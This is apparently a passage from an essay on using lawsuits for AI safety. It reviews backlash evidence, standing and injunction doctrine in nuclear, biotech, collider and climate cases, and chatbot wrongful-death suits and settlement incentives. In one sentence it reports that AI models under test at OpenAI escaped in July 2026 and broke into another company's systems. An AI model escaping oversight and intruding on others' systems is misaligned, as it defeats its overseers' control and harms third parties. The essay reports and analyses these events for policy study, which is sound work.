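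Rosenberg had predicted in his reply to critics that if the Supreme Court overruled *Roe*, the number of legal abortions would fall only modestly in the long run and voters would turn against politicians who opposed abortion. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, and more than a dozen states banned nearly all abortions. The national total still rose, partly because doctors could prescribe pills remotely. This time abortion rights supporters had lost in court, and they mobilized and won all six statewide ballot measures on abortion held in 2022, including in conservative Kansas and Kentucky.

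### Opinion, legislation and organization

The evidence is weakest for backlash in public opinion. Bishin, Hayes, Incantalupo and Smith tested for it directly in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016). In online experiments, they randomly assigned people to read about advances in gay rights or about other subjects, then compared their attitudes. They also compared opinion before and after the Supreme Court's marriage rulings of June 2013. They found no backlash in the general public, in groups inclined to dislike gay people, or among people whose psychological traits might make them especially prone to it.

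These experiments may not show how people reacted to *Baehr* in 1993, because reading one article is a mild experience and by 2013 Americans had been arguing about marriage for twenty years. But national polls are consistent with their results. Keck found that support for same-sex marriage rose over the whole period of litigation, despite some dips. An average can hide polarization, however. Epstein cites research by Franklin and Kosaki finding that *Roe* left overall support for abortion much the same while pushing groups of Americans further apart.

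The evidence of backlash in legislation is much stronger. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, and many states passed bans, in direct response to Hawaii's ruling. Opponents later used *Goodridge* to campaign for the amendments that followed. Most Americans already opposed same-sex marriage in 1993, but few legislators had reason to act until a court made legalization seem possible. A ruling can therefore lead to hostile laws without changing public opinion, by drawing attention to a view the majority already holds.

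It is also well documented that opponents organize against court victories, as the Citizens' Councils and the groups that put marriage bans on the ballot did. It is less clear that lawsuits provoke more backlash than other tactics. Bagenstos, in *Social Change Litigation as Just Another Political Tool*, says critics of litigation too rarely ask what they are comparing it with, and points to the furious reaction against the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed. Maine's legislature legalized same-sex marriage in 2009 without a court order, and voters repealed the law that November by about the same margin by which Californians had approved Proposition 8.

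Cummings (2018) concludes in *Law and Social Movements* that progressive victories so often eroded more because of powerful opponents than because of overreliance on courts. That may be too generous to the lawyers, who can choose which opponents to provoke and when. But it fits AI, where the companies themselves are the most likely source of a backlash. If advocates won a major ruling under state law, the companies could ask Congress to preempt that law, even if most voters approved of the ruling. Advocates would therefore need allies in Congress before they won.

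## Suing over harm that has not yet happened

The plaintiffs in *Brown* and *Obergefell* had already been injured when they sued, because a school or a clerk had turned them away. People who fear frontier AI want judges to prevent a disaster that may never happen. American courts have resisted such claims about nuclear power, genetic engineering, particle physics and the climate. The plaintiffs who made progress usually sued over a smaller injury than the disaster they feared.

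### What federal judges require

Federal courts may decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), a suit over a particle collider, the Ninth Circuit listed three requirements for standing. The plaintiff must have an injury, the defendant must have caused it rather than a third party outside the case, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to redress it.

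A future injury can be grounds for a lawsuit if the threat is credible, but a "speculative fear" cannot. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists, could only guess that the government would use it to listen to their calls.

Suing over a danger to everyone is also difficult because the Supreme Court has refused to hear grievances that large numbers of citizens share about equally. It expects citizens to take those to legislators. Advocacy groups can't easily avoid this by pointing to their own costs. In 2024 the Court held that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not get standing to sue by spending money to campaign against it.

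Even when a plaintiff has standing, judges often defer to a regulator. In the nuclear waste case *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Congress has not created an agency to license frontier AI, so a judge in an AI case may have no expert regulator to defer to. The judge might then be freer to act, or might conclude that Congress should act first.

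Plaintiffs who want a preliminary injunction must show that they will probably win and that they will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm an injunction would do to the defendant. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a suit over Navy sonar and whales, the Supreme Court said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. This makes unlikely catastrophes hard to prevent in court. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths is as bad, on average, as 10,000 certain deaths, but no judge could find that the million deaths will probably happen.

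### Warm lakes and nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies said they would not build nuclear plants if an accident could expose them to unlimited liability. The Act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people who lived near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional.

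The cap would not affect anyone until there was an accident. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) noted that a federal study had put the chance of a catastrophic accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. The plaintiffs therefore also argued that, in normal operation, the plants would heat two lakes people used for recreation and release small amounts of radiation. The trial judge found that Duke probably could not finish the plants without the cap, so striking it down would prevent those harms.

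In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court agreed that this was enough for standing and did not decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough on its own. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the "string of contingencies" connecting the lakes to the cap was too delicate. *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978), in Environmental Law Reporter, makes a similar complaint in its title.

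The plaintiffs then lost on the merits. The trial judge had ruled that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses. One study in the record estimated that an accident with odds of one in a billion per reactor per year could cause $14 billion in damage, 25 times the cap, and 3,300 early deaths. But the US Supreme Court treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which judges uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. The justices thought the far-reaching consequences were another reason to defer to Congress, which had also promised further action after a very large accident.

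The reactor accident at Three Mile Island came nine months later, but the claims stayed far below the cap. Congress has since raised the limit and repeatedly renewed the Act, most recently in 2024. The plaintiffs would have been better off if the justices had found no standing, because their lawsuit ended doubts about the cap's constitutionality that had worried the nuclear industry. The loss was still less damaging than *Plessy* or *Hammer*, since the Court held only that Congress could cap liability, not that it had to.

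### The bacteria that waited three years

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned institutions whose genetic research it funded from releasing genetically engineered organisms outdoors. Two years later it allowed its director to make exceptions. In June 1983 the director approved a plan by two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans with bacteria altered so they would no longer trigger frost. It would have been the first approved release to be carried out.

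The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued that September with two other groups. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. A trial judge stopped the experiment a week before its planned start in May 1984 and barred NIH from approving any others at the institutions it funded.

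On appeal, the D.C. Circuit found in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) that NIH's review had dealt with the spread of the bacteria in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. The sentence predicted that few bacteria would travel and survive, but did not consider what those few might do. The plaintiffs had to show that NIH had failed to examine the possible harm, not that the bacteria were dangerous, and the judges counted this failure as an irreparable injury.

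The judges kept the order against the Berkeley experiment until NIH completed a proper assessment, but they lifted the ban on approving other experiments. NIH could continue approving those case by case if it reviewed each one properly. The trial judge had declined to stop NIH from approving experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily.

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticized the plaintiffs for ignoring NIH's invitation to comment. He noted that NIH's expert committee had approved the final plan 19–0, and he warned against lawsuits that delay a promising science. His complaint about timing was fair, since NIH might have fixed the assessment if anyone had objected earlier. But the unanimous vote doesn't excuse the committee's failure to consider the question.

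In April 1987 a company sprayed similar bacteria on strawberries in California, and the Berkeley team began its own test within days. By then the government had published a framework dividing responsibility for biotechnology among its agencies. The lawsuit delayed the experiment by about three years and forced a better review, but did not stop the technology. The foundation had a similarly mixed result against an Army laboratory in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985). The judge found the Army's environmental assessment inadequate but would not require a study of tests the Army was only considering.

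*Heckler* would be harder to win today. Courts long disagreed about whether skipping an environmental review was itself irreparable harm, according to a Justice Department brief, and some appeals courts came to grant injunctions almost automatically in these cases (Mach 2019). The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2010, when it reversed an order restricting the planting of engineered alfalfa. In 2025 it also told judges to defer heavily to agencies about what a review must cover.

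### The collider that Hawaii could not stop

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii under the same statute to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border. They alleged that its collisions might create a tiny black hole, a magnetic particle that would set off a runaway reaction, or a strangelet, a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of the same matter.

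NEPA applies only to major *federal* actions, so the outcome of *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, depended on the American share of the project. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN, the European organization that ran the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without deciding whether the physics was right. She wrote that Congress had not passed NEPA so that scientists could argue about the collider in federal court.

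By the time she ruled in late September, the collider had already started up and, after nine days, broken down, according to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009). *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (Zyga, 2010) reported that it was running at half its full energy when the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in August 2010. The Ninth Circuit held that Wagner had shown no credible threat. It added that the US government's failure to write an environmental report could not be responsible for "the alleged injury, destruction of the earth", because CERN controlled the machine and was not before the court. Another group of opponents also failed at the European Court of Human Rights, according to Tan, an editor at a Michigan technology law journal.

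The fears were almost certainly baseless. CERN's safety review had found no reason for concern, and the collider has run for years without incident. Judges would probably take a well-supported danger more seriously. But neither Gillmor's reason for dismissing the case nor the Ninth Circuit's point about CERN depended on the quality of the evidence, so the plaintiffs would have lost even if the danger had been real.

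### Juliana and the limits of a judge's power

The young people who sued over climate change had much better evidence. *US Supreme Court declines to revive landmark climate suit* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that 21 plaintiffs, aged 8 to 18, filed the suit in Oregon in 2015. They argued that by promoting fossil fuels, the federal government had violated a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They wanted a judge to order the government to prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

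In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the plaintiffs had concrete injuries and enough evidence of causation to go to trial. But it ruled two to one that federal judges could not provide the remedy they sought, because any effective plan would involve many policy decisions that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. The majority said it reached this conclusion reluctantly.

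The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defenses as an asteroid approaches (quoted in Legal Planet's *Deciding a Climate Case in the Shadow of the Supreme Court*, 2020). Lifson and Bustos (2020) pointed out that judges had ordered ambitious plans after *Brown*, which shows that courts do sometimes supervise complicated reforms. But *Brown* is an awkward example because judges desegregated few Southern schools until Congress helped, and a school district is much easier to supervise than a national energy system.

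The plaintiffs then dropped the plan and asked mainly for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial judge to dismiss that version too, and on March 24, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to University College Cork's *Juliana v US*. The Justice Department had opposed the suit under three presidents.

One of the plaintiffs in Juliana v. United States said in a news release that the case had influenced more than 60 similar suits, but it also became a precedent against young people who sued later. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the way the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounts future harms. The judges called the plaintiffs' theory "sprawling and speculative" (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Axes Kids' 'Sprawling And Speculative' Climate Suit*).

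Two months later, judges relied on *Juliana* again in the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). Children and young adults had challenged three of President Trump's executive orders on energy. Their lawyers had learned from the earlier defeat and asked only for an injunction to stop agencies from carrying out the orders. The judges thought this would still put one trial judge in charge of energy policy, because that judge would have to decide whether each of hundreds of agency actions implemented the orders. The agencies might also have taken the same actions under other laws.

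### Where state courts differ

Rikki Held, one of the *Lighthiser* plaintiffs, had already won a climate case in Montana's state courts. The state constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment, and in 2024 Montana's highest court struck down a law that kept officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Baumhardt describes a similar success that year in Hawaii, where the state's transportation department settled with young plaintiffs and agreed to cut emissions.

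The federal Constitution's limits on standing don't apply in state courts. Each state sets its own rules, and some let people sue who could not sue in federal court. This may explain why the nonprofits that sued in November 2026 to halt frontier AI did so in a state court under a state statute.

State judges can also stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), Illinois's highest court ordered a company to close a hazardous waste site above an abandoned coal mine and remove what it had buried. Experts had testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. The court required a high probability of serious harm, and the village could show it because the danger was local and engineers understood it. Forecasts about future AI models are far less certain, so that standard would be harder to meet.

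### Massachusetts v. EPA and what became of it

The most successful American climate case, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), was about the narrow question of whether the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. In 1999 several groups petitioned the EPA to regulate these gases from new vehicles. The agency refused, saying it lacked the authority, and Massachusetts, other states and environmental groups sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Act covers greenhouse gases as "air pollutants", so the EPA had to decide, on scientific grounds, whether they endanger the public.

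Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking land it owned, even though climate change harms everyone. It did not have to show that vehicle rules would solve the problem. Lifson and Bustos emphasize that the Court accepted a remedy that would only "whittle away" at the harm. The climate evidence resembled that in *Juliana v. United States*, but no judge had to write an energy plan in *Massachusetts* because Congress had already given the job to an agency, and the Court told the agency to do it.

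The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and used that finding to regulate vehicles. It rescinded the finding on February 12, 2026. States including Massachusetts and California challenged the decision on March 19. Their case was still pending in November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a hostile account of the challenge, quotes a motion in which the challengers say that, after the public had commented, the EPA changed its reasons for calling vehicle rules "futile". Environmental and health groups also sued over the repeal procedure, according to *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026).

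The 2007 precedent still stands, but the regulation it produced depended on who ran the EPA. The victory also blocked another kind of lawsuit. Several states had sued power companies, arguing that the companies' emissions were a public nuisance under federal judge-made law. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims, because *Massachusetts* had established that the EPA could regulate the same emissions.

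Local governments turned to state law instead. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 for local climate damage. *Supreme Court's new term kicks off with blockbuster climate change case* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit includes the cost of adapting to that damage. The companies say federal law blocks the suit, and *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration supports them.

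The Supreme Court heard the case on October 5, 2026, after eight years of dispute over whether Boulder could have a trial. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes some justices as doubtful of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, while *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) treats the outcome as open. The ruling, likely by the summer of 2027, could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits proceed, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

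### Narrow claims about AI

Lawyers worried about AI can copy parts of the successful cases, though none transfers easily. *Heckler* depended on an agency's duty to study a risk before approving an experiment. A company that trains a model with its own money usually needs no federal approval, so NEPA gives plaintiffs no duty to enforce. A statute requiring developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release would give them one. A judge could then check whether the company had done the assessment, without first having to decide how dangerous the model was.

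Following *Duke Power*, advocates could look for people whom AI development already harms, such as neighbors of a data center with noisy or polluting generators. These people might have standing to challenge a law that made the data center possible. But a judge who accepted their standing could still uphold the law, and a ruling about generators would not establish anything about the risks of AI models.

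Redress is harder to show when plaintiffs want to stop AI development altogether. American judges have power over Anthropic and OpenAI that they lacked over CERN, but not over most developers abroad. Defendants can argue that a foreign model might cause the disaster even if a court halted development in California. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a partial reduction in the risk was enough in *Massachusetts*. This reply would be more persuasive if they asked the judge to enforce one specific safety duty. A general halt would require the judge to decide which research counts as developing a new model, and the trial judge in *Lighthiser* refused a comparable task because it could require hearings indefinitely.

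## Chatbot injury suits and the effect of settlement

Families who blame a chatbot for a death sue under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Their injury has already happened, so they don't have to convince a judge that a future danger is real. Dozens have sued since 2024, in the first organized wave of AI injury cases. Their suits raise questions that matter for AI safety, such as whether an AI model is a product and how much care its developer owes the people it might hurt. But the defendants in the first of these cases settled before a jury or an appeals court answered those questions.

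### How far the lawyers chose their cases

Two groups filed the first case in October 2024: Tech Justice Law, a public-interest legal group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which opened in 2021 to sue over social media's effects on young people's mental health. The Center for Humane Technology helped launch the case. In 2025, Edelson, a commercial firm known for privacy cases, joined Tech Justice Law to bring the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI.

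The lawyers chose the legal theory, the defendants and the timing. They describe the filings in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Tech Justice Law prepared the first OpenAI suit in the summer of 2025, building largely on what it had learned from suing Character.AI. On November 6, it and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. All seven concerned GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups filed them on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide.

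The chatbot lawyers had less control over who came to them. Edelson invites anyone harmed by a chatbot to fill out a form on its website. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, reached Tech Justice Law after local investigators had told his family nothing for three months about his 15-year-old son's death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The chatbot lawyers represent dozens of families, compared with the six plaintiffs the *Heller* team picked, so their campaign looks more like a mass tort, in which many people sue over injuries from the same product.

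They also cannot stop other lawyers from filing suits over the same events. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a federal suit that will run alongside a state suit over some of the same facts, and either court could rule first.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play real or fictional characters, and he became deeply attached to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

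The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentionally causing emotional distress, and let nearly all the others proceed (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. If an appeals court accepted that argument, courts could also use the ruling to strike down laws about what AI models may produce. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She said the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining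 why words strung together by a language model count as expression. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked in 2024 whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool selects what to remove from a website.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got this wrong. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought she was clearly uncomfortable with the question and pointed to the words "at this stage". Goldman's point matters more for later plaintiffs, because Conway postponed the question and a company that argues it better may get a different answer.

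Garcia also claimed strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Judges generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia had complained that the app didn't verify ages, gave users no way to report problems or block indecent material, and imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these. The distinction between design and content is clear for age checks but less so for mannerisms, because a chatbot imitates them through the words it writes, such as "uhm".

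On negligence, Conway relied on a general rule of Florida law that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions, and held that releasing the app to the public had created such a risk. She found no authority for the argument by Garcia's lawyers that the company had a special duty because it controlled the chatbot. Her reliance on the general rule is probably the most useful part of the ruling for AI safety, because the rule does not depend on the user being a child or on the harm coming from a conversation.

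Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free speech group FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that without an immediate appeal, the ruling might stand for years or never reach a higher court. The trial court refused the request in July 2025, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

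A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability in the filings (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Other lawyers can still cite Conway's opinion, but it doesn't bind other judges because it is a federal trial ruling.

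### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged him to kill himself. Their law firm, Edelson, says its investigators found that, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for Adam's death.

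Tech Justice Law soon left the case to Edelson, and the former partners then disagreed about whether a single judge should manage all the California cases. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center requested this in November 2025, arguing that appeals courts had said little about chatbot injuries and that separate judges might contradict one another. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. On February 3, 2026, a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases, including the Raines', which was the oldest, and paused them all until a new judge took over.

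In July 2026, Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, counted about two dozen suits and reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability.

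That dispute matters more because the cases are coordinated. Schulman's answer would apply to all 33, and the February order sends appeals to a single district of California's Court of Appeal, whose published opinions bind trial courts across the state. Courts in other states may answer the question first. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states did in October, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

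### Why settled cases make little law

The law professor Marc Galanter gave the classic explanation of why a company might pay to avoid a ruling. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes "one-shotters", who are seldom in court, from "repeat players", who face similar cases again and again. An injured person is usually a one-shotter and needs the money from this case. An insurer or a large company is a repeat player and also cares about the rule that will govern future cases, so it can give up money in one case to avoid an unfavorable rule, or spend more than a case is worth to get a favorable one.

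For example, suppose a company expects 100 more claims and can settle each for $1 million while the law is uncertain. If an appeals court ruled against it, each claim would cost $3 million, and if the court ruled for it, the claims would be worthless. Compared with settling those claims now, a loss would cost the company an extra $200 million and a win would save it $100 million. If the company thinks it has an even chance, a ruling would cost it $50 million on average, so it should be willing to offer the family up to $50 million more than their own claim is worth. If it thinks the chance of losing is only 20 percent, it expects to gain $40 million from a ruling and should refuse to settle. With these figures, it should settle whenever the chance of losing is above one in three.

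Catherine Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, looked for this pattern in opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993, a new statute that gave many American workers a right to unpaid leave. Judges had no precedents for interpreting it, and Albiston examined which stages of a lawsuit let them make rules. An employer that wins an early motion gets an opinion that ends the case and guides later judges, but an employer that loses one can settle before the court goes any further. Workers with strong claims therefore tended to get what they wanted and drop out of the case law, while judges interpreted the statute through the claims that remained. Albiston called this the paradox of "losing by winning" and argued that the early opinions could influence later ones.

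This evidence is indirect because published opinions can't show what judges would have written in the cases that settled. There is also a competing theory, proposed by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in 1984, that parties settle cases that clearly favor either side and litigate the close ones, which would leave published law roughly balanced. But that prediction depends on both sides having equal amounts at stake, and a grieving family and an AI company usually don't.

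*Garcia* only partly fits the pattern. The companies settled after losing the main motion, as Galanter would expect, but they had first asked for an appeal, so they evidently weren't trying to avoid all appellate review. The remaining opinion also favors plaintiffs. By settling, Garcia gave up the chance to win a binding precedent but removed the risk that an appeals court would declare chatbot output protected speech. An advocate who feared that ruling might have welcomed the settlement.

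Conway's own opinion shows how courts have fewer rulings to rely on when suits settle or otherwise end early. One of the decisions she used to classify Character.AI as a product was a recommendation in a suit against the dating app Grindr. The trial judge in that case never adopted it because the parties agreed to dismiss the suit first.

The plaintiffs' lawyers are now repeat players too. They reuse their research and experts, and they have enough clients that one settlement won't end the litigation. But they can't insist on a ruling, because the client decides whether to accept an offer. Commercial law firms also have their own reason to welcome a settlement, since that is often when they get paid. State attorneys general settle as well, even though they don't need compensation for a child's death. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by states over teenagers' use of social media.

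### What these suits can decide about AI safety

A ruling that AI models are products would matter beyond chatbots, because a person injured by an AI agent could then sue over a defective design without having to prove that the developer was careless. Tech Justice Law reports that a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices in March 2026, which gives plaintiffs some reason for optimism. Plaintiffs in design-defect cases often point to a safer alternative, but AI developers can answer that they never programmed the harmful response and can't say exactly what produced it. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, making this point about generative AI in 2025.

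John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability for AI because judges see the injured person but not the many people a system helps. This worry is reasonable for useful systems that occasionally fail, but weaker for failures that a developer could have prevented cheaply. His argument is also compatible with holding careless companies liable for negligence.

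The suits may also establish a duty to people who never used the product. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that the company had flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence but failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). These cases are closer than *Garcia* to the harms AI safety groups fear, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would also be bystanders.

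Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, which could show whether a developer ignored its safety staff. Garcia's claim that Google had aided Character Technologies survived partly because she alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about the underlying model. But companies that fear disclosure might write down fewer warnings, unless judges or legislators give them credit for researching risks. The public may also never see the documents. The lawyers in the ChatGPT cases expect to need complex protective orders, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the evidence at trial.

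None of this deals directly with catastrophic risk. An injury suit normally begins after the injury, and a company can't pay more than it has. A developer worth $500 billion would lose no more in court over a $5 trillion disaster than over a $500 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Investigators may also struggle to show which model helped someone plan an attack, whereas ChatGPT's logs record what it told a particular teenager. A separate claim by Iowa over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents may come closest to addressing catastrophic risk.

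The physicist and AI safety advocate Max Tegmark nevertheless sees the chatbot cases as a start. In Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, he says they could lead to rules requiring companies to test models for specific harms before release, and could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". He concedes that such rules would be narrower than the safety testing some people want. They would still be valuable if legislators could later add dangerous capabilities to the list of harms.

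### Product changes and new laws

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. The company was facing several lawsuits, but the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating chatbots' effects on children, so the decision can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Lawyers for the families worried about how the company would carry out the ban and about the effect on teenagers who depended on the chatbots and would suddenly lose them.

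On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about helping people, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted. The company introduced parental controls about a month later. The timing suggests that the lawsuit, or the publicity around it, at least hurried OpenAI, though the company might have acted anyway.

Garcia and the Raines testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Edelson says this helped bring about two federal bills, the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act, though it is describing its own influence and neither bill has become law. As introduced, the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle by statute the question OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco.

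The link is stronger for California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and lets people injured by a violation sue. Its sponsor introduced it about three months after Garcia filed her case, and Garcia campaigned for it. The lawsuit gave her court documents to show legislators, though she could have told them about her son without suing, and reporters would probably have covered his death anyway. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) cited her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's ruling, so senators could read the company's argument that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots had written to a 14-year-old.

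## How accidents change law, and what the AI incidents of 2026 changed

California passed its law on companion chatbots within a year of Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of one teenager, while some disasters that killed many more people have led to almost no new law. Political scientists have studied this difference since the 1980s, and their findings matter to anyone who would rather prepare proposals and wait for an accident than sue before one. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI escaped and broke into another company's systems, which was a mild version of the accident many AI safety advocates had expected.

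### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon, who introduced the idea of a policy window, interviewed people working on health and transportation policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why officials take up one subject and ignore others that look just as urgent. He concluded that officials rarely start with a problem and then look for the best solution, so he treated problems, proposals and politics as separate streams.

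DeLeo and colleagues explain that officials learn of problems from worsening statistics, from complaints about an existing program, or from a crisis that gives the subject what Kingdon called "a little push". Meanwhile, specialists in universities, agencies and lobbying groups draft and revise proposals and criticize each other's, sometimes for decades. In politics, the public mood is what elected officials believe the public wants, and they may be wrong.

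Advocates therefore often have a proposal long before anyone else cares about a problem it could solve. Supporters of urban mass transit presented much the same proposal first as an answer to traffic congestion, then to air pollution, and then, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, to the energy shortage.

Kingdon gave several reasons why windows close quickly. Legislators may feel they have dealt with a problem once they have passed a law, however weak. A sympathetic official may leave, or another crisis may take over the news. Sometimes nobody has a workable bill ready. DeLeo and colleagues also describe an older theory by Anthony Downs, in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem and then loses interest as it learns what the solutions would cost.

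Kingdon's account is easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because in hindsight almost any new law seems to have passed when problem, proposal and politics came together. Kingdon also used "focusing event" loosely enough to include a policymaker's personal experience. With Thomas Birkland's narrower definition, researchers could count such events and compare what followed.

### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

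*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, drawing much of its evidence from testimony at congressional hearings. Birkland coded what witnesses talked about, whether they were discussing a particular disaster, and their attitude toward existing policy. He could then see who joined the debate after a disaster and what they asked for, which a count of news stories would have missed.

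Birkland expected a disaster to get more attention if it did more damage, affected more people, received more news coverage and drew more groups into the debate. In a later lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), Birkland reported that this model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. When witnesses at earthquake hearings were not discussing a particular disaster, they still had a policy to promote, and talked mostly about the federal program for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind.

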